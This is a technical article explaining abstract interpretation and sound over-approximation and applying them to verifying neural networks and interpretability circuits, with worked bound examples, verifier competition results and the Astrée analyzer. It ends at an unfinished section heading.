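# Sound over-approximation as a standard for interpretability claims about neural networks

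## Sound over-approximation and how interpretability claims are tested

Abstract interpretation is a theory from computer science for working out facts that hold for every possible run of a program, without running it on every input. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in the 1970s to analyze ordinary software. Its results are often bounds, for example that a variable always stays between 0 and 255. Researchers now apply it to neural networks, where it can bound a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs.

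Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger and separate field, try to find out how a trained network computes its outputs, often by arguing that a small part of the network is responsible for some behavior. They test these explanations mostly by experiment on inputs from a dataset, so an explanation that passes is only known to work on the inputs tested. Some researchers have begun to ask for explanations from which a computer can derive a bound on the network's behavior that holds for every input in a stated region.

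### Why program analysis settles for bounds

A program analyst wants to know what a program can do over all its runs. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, calls the set of those runs the program's concrete semantics and explains that no computer can work it out in general. The obstacle is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

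To sketch the proof, suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it computes squares. For any program P and input i, we can write a new program that runs P on i, discards the result, and then returns the square of its own argument. The new program computes squares exactly when P halts on i. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program halts on any input, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

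Every automatic tool must therefore fail on some programs, and its designer chooses how. Cousot's reference page *Abstract Interpretation*, last updated in 2008, lists the options: the tool may never finish, miss errors, or report errors that cannot happen. Testing can miss errors because it covers only some of the possible runs. Bounded model checking is considered a formal method, but it can also miss errors because it explores only the first steps of each run.

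Abstract interpretation instead covers all the real runs and possibly some that never happen. If none of the runs it covers reaches an error state, no real run does either. An over-approximation is a set that contains every value a computation can produce, and possibly others. An analysis is sound if no case in the region it covers violates the bounds it states. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. For programs in general, an automatic analysis that always finishes cannot be both sound and complete.

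Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass through a typical neural network, because the pass runs a fixed number of arithmetic steps and then stops. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a verifier can answer exactly when the network, the input region and the property all consist of linear pieces. Exact answers can take too much computation, so practical verifiers often use bounds instead. The theory of sound over-approximation therefore carries over to networks, but the reason for approximating is limited computation rather than undecidability.

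### Computing on descriptions of sets

Cousot and Cousot (1977) presented abstract interpretation as a unified approach to program analysis techniques that had looked unrelated. The common idea is to run the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. An abstract domain is the family of descriptions that an analysis uses. For numbers, the simplest useful domain is intervals, where [l, u] stands for every number from l to u.

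The abstraction map α takes a set of values to a description of it. For example, it takes the set {−1, 0.5, 3} to the interval [−1, 3]. The concretization map γ takes a description to the set of all values it covers, here every real number from −1 to 3. Applying α and then γ may add values to the original set, as it does here, but must never remove any.

The program's operations need counterparts as well. For an operation F, such as an addition or one layer of a network, a transfer function F# is a rule that carries a description through that operation. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, give the condition for a sound one, which must hold for every description z:

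F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z))

This means that applying the real operation to any value that z covers must give a result inside the description that the transfer function returns.

The sum of two intervals [l, u] and [l′, u′] is [l + l′, u + u′]. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) proves this rule sound in one line: if x lies between l and u, and y between l′ and u′, then x + y lies between l + l′ and u + u′. The rule for an increasing function is even simpler, which is to apply the function to both ends. This covers the ReLU, a common building block of networks, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

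Sound rules remain sound when chained. If F# is sound for F and G# is sound for G, then G(F(γ(z))) lies inside G(γ(F#(z))), which lies inside γ(G#(F#(z))). Proving one rule sound for each kind of operation therefore gives a sound analysis of every network built from those operations, whatever its weights. To prove a property, the verifier applies these rules layer by layer to a description of the input region, then checks whether everything the final description covers has the property.

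Because a rule must hold for every description, rules are hard to write for more complicated operations and domains. Gu and colleagues had language models propose transfer functions and used an automatic solver to test each proposal against all descriptions at once. They included any counterexample the solver found in the next round of prompting. One of their examples is HardSigmoid, a function with only three straight pieces, for which the literature had offered no sound rule in DeepPoly, a widely used domain.

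### A bound that is true and still proves too little

Consider a program that takes a number x between −1 and 1 and returns x·x. The interval rule for multiplication, as Albarghouthi gives it, computes the four products of the end points and keeps the smallest and the largest. Both factors have the interval [−1, 1], so the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and the rule returns [−1, 1].

The true range of x·x is [0, 1]. The computed bound contains all of it, so the bound is sound, and it proves that x·x never exceeds 1. It is too imprecise to prove that x·x is never negative, even though this is true. Failing to prove a true property because the bound is imprecise is called a false alarm.

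For two unrelated numbers x and y in [−1, 1], the product can be −1, so the multiplication rule is exactly right to return [−1, 1]. The rule gives too wide an interval for x·x because it takes two intervals with no record that both describe the same number. Albarghouthi shows the same effect in a tiny network that adds x to −x. The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. Other domains, such as zonotopes, track some relations between values but require more computation. An analyst can also split the input region. The multiplication rule returns [0, 1] both for x in [−1, 0] and for x in [0, 1], and together the two runs prove that x·x is never negative on [−1, 1].

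If a sound analysis verifies a property, the property holds for every case in the region. A failure to verify it may mean that the property is false, or only that the bound was too loose, and the analyst needs either a concrete counterexample or a tighter analysis to find out which.

Soundness alone does not make an analysis useful. A transfer function that always returned the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity would be sound for any operation that returns a number, but the bound would be vacuous, meaning that it proves nothing. A sound analysis also needs precision, which is how little the over-approximation exceeds the true set of values. Rice's theorem makes some false alarms unavoidable for programs in general, but Cousot reports that industry has used analyzers that produce few or none on specific families of programs. ASTRÉE, an analyzer suited to control software, gets its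 precision by combining many abstract domains.

### What interpretability researchers look for

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the field as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Under the review's definition, someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

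Single neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is roughly a direction in the space of a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that stands for one concept. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, provided only a few are active at a time. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that features still lack a satisfying formal definition, which matters for proving theorems about them.

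The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its first half turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its second half rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each position in the list is a candidate feature. A transcoder is built the same way but trained to predict the next layer's activations, so it imitates a step of the computation instead of only re-describing the activations at one layer. Both are replacement networks, which are sparse, more readable substitutes for part of a model.

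A sparse autoencoder never perfectly rebuilds the activations it replaces. When researchers inserted one with 16 million candidate features into GPT-4, the model's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to the review. Some researchers add an "error node" that holds whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, which restores the original activations but leaves the missing part unexplained.

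A neural network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are components (neurons, attention heads or features) and whose edges carry values between them. A circuit is a subgraph claimed to drive some behavior, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Automatic methods for finding circuits commonly start from the whole graph and delete components one at a time, as long as the output of the remaining graph stays close to that of the full model.

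To run a circuit by itself, a researcher has to replace the activations of the deleted parts with other values, such as zero, an average over many inputs, or values recorded on a different input. This is called patching, and it tests what the replaced components contribute. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the model is given "the capital of France is", and the researcher overwrites some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the overwritten components carried information about the country. The choice of replacement affects the result. For instance, a component's activation may never have been zero during training, so setting it to zero may affect the rest of the network in ways that have little to do with the behavior under study.

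### Faithfulness on a sample

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. For a circuit C in a model G, researchers usually take a dataset of n inputs, run both, and average some distance d between the two outputs:

(1/n) · [d(C(x₁), G(x₁)) + … + d(C(xₙ), G(xₙ))]

The distance may be a squared error, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. (Circuit researchers also speak of "completeness", by which they mean that a circuit leaves out no important component. That has nothing to do with a complete analysis in the sense above.)

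Sharkey and colleagues cite 2024 work by Joseph Miller and others in which circuits approximated a model's average performance on a task well but its behavior on any single input badly. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is right on every input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each input, and the mismatch still varied greatly from one input to the next, which suggests that fitting one circuit to many inputs is not the only cause. The paper attributes most of the poor scores to the way the mismatch measure interacts with the scores that the search gives to edges, and much less to important edges that the search missed. A bad score on one input is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is wrong.

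The average itself changes with the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a finite sample. It resamples the dataset, repeats the search, and measures how many edges the resulting circuits share and how much their errors vary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that resampling alone can separate two faithfulness estimates for the same circuit by a median of 5.6 points across the task variants it examined. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one task, the figure was about 122 points, because the score divides by the gap between the full model and an empty circuit, which was close to zero on that task.

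Larger datasets shrink this kind of noise, but they do not show what happens on inputs the dataset lacks. For example, suppose a toy network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x − 3), and the proposed circuit keeps the first term and sets the second to zero. The two agree exactly whenever x is at least −3. If test inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), about one in 740 falls below −3. A test set of 100 inputs therefore has roughly an 87% chance of containing none, in which case the measured gap is exactly zero. Even the average gap over the whole distribution is only about 0.0004, although the gap is 2 at x = −5 and keeps growing as x decreases.

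Random sampling can limit the plausible failure rate. If 1,000 independent draws show no failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that failures make up less than about 0.3% of draws from that distribution. They still can't say whether a particular untested input will fail, and the bound no longer applies when inputs come from elsewhere, such as from a user looking for failures. Testing every input is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word pieces that language models read, there are about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens.

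Hadad and colleagues raise the same objection against circuits in image classifiers, where small changes to an input can break the agreement between circuit and model. They extend it to patching: a circuit may look faithful with the replacement values that somebody happened to record and fail with slightly different ones. Their remedy for inputs is to demand, for a region Z and a tolerance δ, that

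‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

This standard limits the worst case in a claim region, the set of inputs or internal states over which a statement is meant to hold, rather than the average over a sample. The toy circuit can meet this standard. Its gap from the model is ReLU(−x − 3). For x in [−3, 3], interval arithmetic puts −x − 3 in [−6, 0] and the gap in [0, 0], which proves that the circuit is exact on that region. For x in [−5, 5], it puts the gap in [0, 2], which proves a tolerance of 2. No smaller tolerance holds, because the gap equals 2 at x = −5.

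The method of computing the bound matters here as much as it did for x·x. Bounding the model and the circuit separately over inputs in [−3, 3] gives [0, 3] for each, and subtracting one interval from the other gives a gap anywhere in [−3, 3]. That bound is sound but nearly useless, because it allows for the model and the circuit receiving different inputs. Hadad and colleagues avoid this by joining the model and its circuit into one network with a shared input before passing it to a verifier.

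If an explanation had to come with a bound that holds on a whole claim region, interpretability researchers would have to state where the explanation is supposed to hold, how large an error it allows, and what values the unexplained parts may take. Published circuits seldom come with all three. Researchers would also face a kind of failure that sampling does not produce, in which the explanation is right but the bound is too loose to show it.

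## How bounds are computed through a neural network

The tightness of a bound depends largely on which relations between values the verifier tracks through the network. A typical network alternates between affine steps, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add constants, and nonlinear steps, often ReLUs, which act on each result separately. The verifier needs a rule for each kind of step in whichever abstract domain it uses.

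Most verifiers use intervals, zonotopes or linear relaxations, sometimes in combination. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how these differ:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂, for x in [−1, 1]

At most one of the two neurons is positive at a time, and y is the absolute value of x. The true output range is therefore [0, 1].

### Intervals

An affine step computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each xⱼ lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ]. To get the lower bound on z, the verifier replaces xⱼ with lⱼ where the weight wⱼ is positive and with uⱼ where it is negative. The opposite choices give the upper bound. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole calculation takes only about twice as much compute as running the network once.

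In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], and the rule for sums puts y in [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. As with x·x, the error comes from treating the two values as independent.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of those links. It describes each value as a center plus multiples of shared error terms, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1:

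z = a + c₁e₁ + … + cₖeₖ

Two values that share an error term vary together. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) gives the same definition in matrix form and traces its use in network verification to DeepZ, a 2018 method by Gagandeep Singh and others.

Affine steps are exact on zonotopes, because the verifier can apply the weights directly to the centers and the coefficients. For a ReLU, it first reads off the range of z: l is the center minus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and u is the center plus that sum. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. If zero lies strictly between l and u, researchers call the neuron unstable, and the rule has to approximate. DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l):

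λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λl

The lower line is sound because λ lies between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two endpoints of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph never rises above it. The verifier describes the strip between the lines by adding a new error term e and writing the output as λz + μ + μe, where μ = −λl/2.

In the example, x is simply e₁. Both ReLUs have the input range [−1, 1], so λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4:

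h₁ = 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4

h₂ = 1/4 − e₁/2 + e₃/4

y = 1/2 + e₂/4 + e₃/4

The shared term e₁ cancels in the sum, which leaves y in [0, 1], the exact range. But the zonotope for h₁ alone covers [−1/2, 1], which is looser than the interval domain's [0, 1]. Neither domain is always tighter, so a verifier can run both and keep the better result. Every unstable ReLU also adds an error term to the zonotope. Albarghouthi notes that implementers often cap the number of terms, which makes the analysis faster but less precise.

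### Linear relaxations

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, bound each neuron from above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons. In DeepPoly, as Gu and colleagues define it, a description holds four things for each neuron: a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound, and the two numbers l and u. An affine step needs no approximation, because its own formula serves as both linear bounds. For an unstable ReLU the bounds are:

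αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any α from 0 to 1

The upper line is the same as in DeepZ, but the lower line no longer has to be parallel to it. (The slope α is unrelated to the abstraction map, which the literature writes with the same letter.)

The verifier then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain, and then finds the largest value of the resulting linear function over the input region.

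In the example, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Both bounds are functions of the same input, so the x terms cancel when the bounds are added, giving y ≤ 1. With α = 0 for both neurons, the lower bound on y is 0, so the result is again exactly [0, 1].

The choice of α can greatly affect how tight the bound is. DeepPoly uses whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which is 1 if u > −l and 0 otherwise. If the input region is [−1, 3] instead, this rule gives slope 1 for h₁ and slope 0 for h₂, so y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1. Interval arithmetic gives the tighter bound y ≥ 0. Using the same slope for both neurons also gives y ≥ 0, because the lower lines αx and −αx cancel. α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so the bound is valid whenever the search stops.

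To prove that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region, a verifier bounds the margin, the amount by which the highest output exceeds the next highest. Subtracting one output from another is an affine step, so the verifier can add it to the network and let shared terms cancel, instead of bounding the two outputs separately. Hadad and colleagues join a model and its circuit into one network with a shared input, which also lets shared terms cancel.

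### Splitting a region into cases

Even intervals are exact on the example if the verifier splits the region at x = 0. For x in [−1, 0], h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ is 0. Both halves give y in [0, 1], and together they cover the whole region.

In branch and bound, the verifier first bounds the whole region. If that fails to prove the property, it splits the region and bounds each part, then keeps splitting only the parts where the proof still fails. Splitting the input region works well with a handful of inputs, but an image has thousands, so verifiers for larger networks usually split on unstable neurons instead. One case assumes z ≥ 0, where ReLU(z) = z, and the other assumes z ≤ 0, where ReLU(z) = 0. ReLU is linear in each case, so that neuron no longer needs a relaxation.

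For a network made only of affine steps and ReLUs, splitting every unstable neuron eventually leaves linear problems that a solver can solve exactly, so the analysis is complete as well as sound, given enough time. But n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. The method is practical only if tight bounds let the verifier discard most branches early.

An assumption such as z ≥ 0 also constrains the input, and a verifier can easily fail to use that constraint. In the example, if a verifier uses x ≥ 0 to simplify h₁ but still lets x range over [−1, 1], it gets y ≥ x from h₁ = x and h₂ ≥ 0, and therefore only y ≥ −1. It can use the constraint by subtracting βx from y for some β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 in this case, y ≥ y − βx, so any lower bound on y − βx is also a lower bound on y. With β = 1, the bound becomes x − x = 0.

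The verifier α,β-CROWN takes its name from these two sets of adjustable numbers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes it as combining linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound. For smaller networks, it can also use an exact optimization solver. The 2025 version added a step that discards parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already settled, which more than halved the running time on some control problems.

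### Rules for other functions

Networks use many nonlinear functions besides ReLU, and each needs its own sound rule. The pattern used for ReLU does not always work for them. HardSigmoid, for example, is 0 up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays there. On the region [−5, 5], the line joining the end points of its graph is (x + 5)/10. This line is not an upper bound, because at x = 3 it equals 0.8 while the function equals 1. The line (x + 5)/8 is sound on this region, but a rule has to supply a sound line for every possible l and u.

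The language-model system of Gu and colleagues searches for such rules automatically. It checks each proposal for syntax and type errors, and a second language model repairs any errors. The system then scores the proposal by how far it is from being sound, and only sound rules score zero. If the automatic solver finds no proposal sound, the next round starts from the one with the lowest score. The resulting rules matched hand-written ones for common functions.

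The system accepts a rule only after the solver proves it, so a language model's mistakes are harmless as long as the solver is correct.

### Why attention is harder

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain operations that are much harder to bound than a ReLU. In an attention head, each position i in the text has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, all of them affine functions of the head's inputs. For n positions and query vectors of length d, the head computes:

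sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/(exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

The scores s measure how well a query matches each key. The middle line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values.

An affine layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, but an attention head multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For a single product qk, with q in [l, u] and k in [l′, u′], two planes bound it from below and two from above:

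qk ≥ l′q + lk − l·l′ and qk ≥ u′q + uk − u·u′

qk ≤ u′q + lk − l·u′ and qk ≤ l′q + uk − u·l′

Each follows from multiplying two factors that cannot be negative. Expanding (q − l)(k − l′) ≥ 0, for example, gives the first one.

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues used planes like these in an early transformer verifier in 2020, and Gregory Bonaert and colleagues carried zonotopes through attention in 2021. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports that Shi's verifier always used the same plane of the two available on each side, although the other is often tighter. Using both would be more precise, but the number of planes would grow exponentially with the number of layers.

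Any weighted average of two sound planes is also sound, and Liu and colleagues look for a good one. They write the larger of two planes A and B as A + ReLU(B − A), so that existing methods for choosing a ReLU's lower slope can choose the weights. For x·x with x in [−1, 1], the two lower planes are −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, and either one allows values down to −3. Their average is −1, which is no better than interval arithmetic and still below the true minimum of 0. On 1,400 verification tasks with ten sentiment classifiers, including the small language model TinyBERT, their method was more precise than Shi's for most tasks but slower.

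Other domains avoid this loss but have other drawbacks. For example, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can represent a product of error terms exactly.

Softmax causes a different problem, because every weight depends on every score. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose scores both lie in [−1, 1]. Each weight then lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 1, the output is exactly 1, since the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, so it returns roughly [0.24, 1.76].

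*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the exact minimum of c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ when only an interval is known for each score. If all scores but one stay fixed, the sum can only rise, only fall or stay constant as the remaining score increases, so some minimum has every score at an end of its interval. That leaves 2ⁿ combinations, but the minimum can be reached by setting the scores with the smallest coefficients to their upper ends and the rest to their lower ends. After sorting the coefficients, the verifier needs to compare only n + 1 candidates, or 129 for 128 positions.

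The tests used small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03. For images cut into 16 patches, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 20% with ordinary CROWN to 78%. The gain was smaller on harder problems. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose from 3% to 13%. For clothing images and a model with further layers after the attention, the share of all test images that could be certified rose from 6% to 14%.

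No sound method that uses only the score intervals can give tighter bounds on this step. Tighter bounds have to use relations that the intervals discard, such as how a change in one input moves several scores together. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses a convex optimization method that takes more computation than linear bounds. Its certificates were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head tested, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

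Transformers also normalize their activations, usually by subtracting the mean at each position and dividing by the standard deviation. If the bounds allow the standard deviation to approach zero, the quotient can become very large. Some researchers change the network to avoid this. The vision transformers in the competition described below use batch normalization, which uses fixed statistics after training and is therefore another affine step.

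### What the tools can verify

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, an input region, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks on tasks such as image classification, aircraft collision avoidance and power grid control, with networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

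It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, produced only 544 proofs. The tools differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that branch and bound accounts for much of the winner's success.

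The overall rate flatters the tools somewhat, because almost a third of the instances concern two tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
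| ml4acopf | Power grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ViT | Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network but only 61.5% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, which have two or three layers and three attention heads. The size of the input region also matters, and in some of the VGGNet16 instances only one pixel can vary. The rows are not strictly comparable because the benchmarks' designers chose the instances. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample.

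Results on a full test set give a fairer idea of everyday performance. In tests for another benchmark, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. It ran out of time on about 5% of all the questions, and on 14% of those about one of the networks. All six were trained with a method meant to yield provable robustness, so ordinary networks of the same size may well be harder to verify.

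None of these networks is close to a modern language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026) check explanations one layer at a time because, as they write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model.

The competition also shows that a sound method does not guarantee a sound program. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, at least partly because of a late bug in how it wrote counterexamples. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such test for a claimed proof. They usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

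The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, far more than any other entry, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most instances with known counterexamples. One remedy is to use benchmarks with known answers, and the competition includes two. Ladner and colleagues also have a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

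## How precision trades against computing cost

Tighter bounds usually take more computation. People who analyze ordinary programs faced this tradeoff decades before anyone verified a neural network. One group kept its analyzer sound by specializing it for a narrow family of programs, while others gave up soundness so their tools would work on almost any code.

### Intervals, octagons and polyhedra

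Intervals bound one variable at a time. Convex polyhedra, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced as an abstract domain in 1978, can express any set of linear inequalities among the variables. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* describes a compromise that allows at most two variables per inequality, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. In two dimensions, such inequalities enclose a shape with at most eight sides.

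| Domain | What it can express | Cost for n variables |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | l ≤ x ≤ u | Memory and time grow in proportion to n |
| Octagons | ±x ± y ≤ c | Memory grows with n², time with n³ |
| Polyhedra | c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ c | Memory grows exponentially in practice |

One of Miné's examples is a program that simulates a random walk. A position a starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 in each of m steps. The program then uses a as an index into an array that runs from −m to m. The index is always valid, but interval analysis cannot prove this because the value of m is unknown until the program runs. The octagon analysis establishes that a − i ≤ 0 after i steps and that i − m ≤ 0. Adding the two gives a − m ≤ 0, and the lower limit follows in the same way.

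The analysis takes cubic time because, for every pair of variables, it checks whether adding the bounds that link them through a third variable gives a tighter bound. Doubling the number of variables therefore multiplies the time by about eight.

Octagons are a poor fit for neural networks because an affine step relates each neuron to many others with arbitrary weights. Zonotopes and linear relaxations represent such a step exactly, which is one reason verifiers tend to use them instead.

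### Widening

A program may run a loop any number of times, and a sound analysis has to cover all of them. Suppose x starts at 0 and each pass replaces it with x/2 + 1. The values are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, always below 2. The analysis needs an interval that contains the starting value and that x never leaves. If it extends the interval after each pass just enough to include the new values, it gets [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on, and never finishes.

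Widening forces the analysis to finish by replacing a bound that is still growing with a much larger one. The simplest version replaces it with infinity. Here, the resulting range for x is every number from 0 upwards, which is sound but too wide to show that x stays small.

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) uses a list of thresholds instead. With thresholds 1, 10, 100 and infinity, the upper bound in the example rises to 1 and then to 10. The loop takes [0, 10] to [1, 6], which lies inside [0, 10], so the analysis can stop. Any threshold of at least 2 would have worked. Because the list is finite, the bound can rise only a limited number of times.

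The analysis can then recover some precision in a second phase, called narrowing, by applying the loop's rule again. In this case, narrowing tightens [0, 10] to [0, 6], then to [0, 4]. Each of these intervals is sound, so the analysis can stop after any step.

### Astrée

Blanchet and colleagues designed their analyzer, later named Astrée, to prove that a C program never divides by zero, reads outside an array, overflows or does anything else with an undefined result. An engineer has to investigate every alarm, so precision mattered as much as soundness. They estimated that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, clearing them by hand would take several person-years. General-purpose analyzers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of basic operations, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*.

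The main test program had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables. The team's original analyzer gave 1,200 false alarms. After improving it, Blanchet and colleagues reported 11 false alarms from a run of 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC. In November 2003, Astrée proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, free of such errors in 1 hour 20 minutes, with no false alarms. Airbus later used it for the A380 before that aircraft's first flight.

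The team achieved this by specializing the analysis. They picked a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error and assumed that every alarm on it was false. They traced alarms back to the point where the analysis lost precision, then improved a transfer function, changed the widening or added a new domain. A single problem often caused dozens or hundreds of alarms.

For example, control software is full of digital filters, which compute each new value from the previous two. Take

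X′ = 1.5X − 0.7Y + t

where X and Y are the last two values and the input t lies in [−1, 1]. If X and Y lie in [−M, M], interval arithmetic allows X′ to reach 2.2M + 1. The interval grows on every pass, and widening takes it to infinity. The team's solution was a domain of ellipses. If X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² ≤ 37.5 holds before a pass, their theorem guarantees that it also holds for the new pair of values. A filter that starts at zero therefore stays between about −13.8 and 13.8. (This leaves out rounding errors, which Astrée also bounds.)

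The team also limited its use of the domains that need the most computation. Once the analyzer had split up the arrays, the program had over 21,000 variables, and a single octagon covering all of them would have needed a matrix of about 1.8 billion entries. The analyzer instead grouped variables that appear in the same block of code, which gave 2,600 octagons with an average of four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result, and a rerun with just those took 40 minutes.

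Astrée's developers gave up generality to make it both precise and scalable. *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot et al., 2009) reports that false alarms are very rare on the family of programs the tool was built for, but that it is likely to be imprecise on others. Programs in this family consist of one large loop, and most of their code is generated automatically from diagrams. Astrée does not support recursion, dynamic memory allocation or concurrency. After about seven years of work by four or five people, it could analyze programs of up to a million lines within those limits.

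Even within the family, a new program can need more tuning. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe how Airbus engineers analyzed a control program of 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the first gave 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used piece of code where the tool widened too often. A new option to widen half as often cut the total to 327.

Many of the remaining alarms were for possible division by zero in a function that divided by the difference between two neighboring table entries, which was never zero. The analysis did not preserve the fact that the entries were neighbors, the same kind of error as with x·x. The engineers told Astrée to analyze each table position separately, which left 11 alarms. At least one of these was genuine, because the program checked two hardware inputs and then divided by their sum, but the inputs could change in between. The engineers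 eventually got the count down to zero.

Extending the approach to avionics software whose tasks run concurrently was slower. After four years, AstréeA, the version for such software, could analyze a program of 1.6 million lines, "albeit with many alarms", according to *INS*, a project summary from ANR, the French research funding agency.

### Tools that gave up soundness

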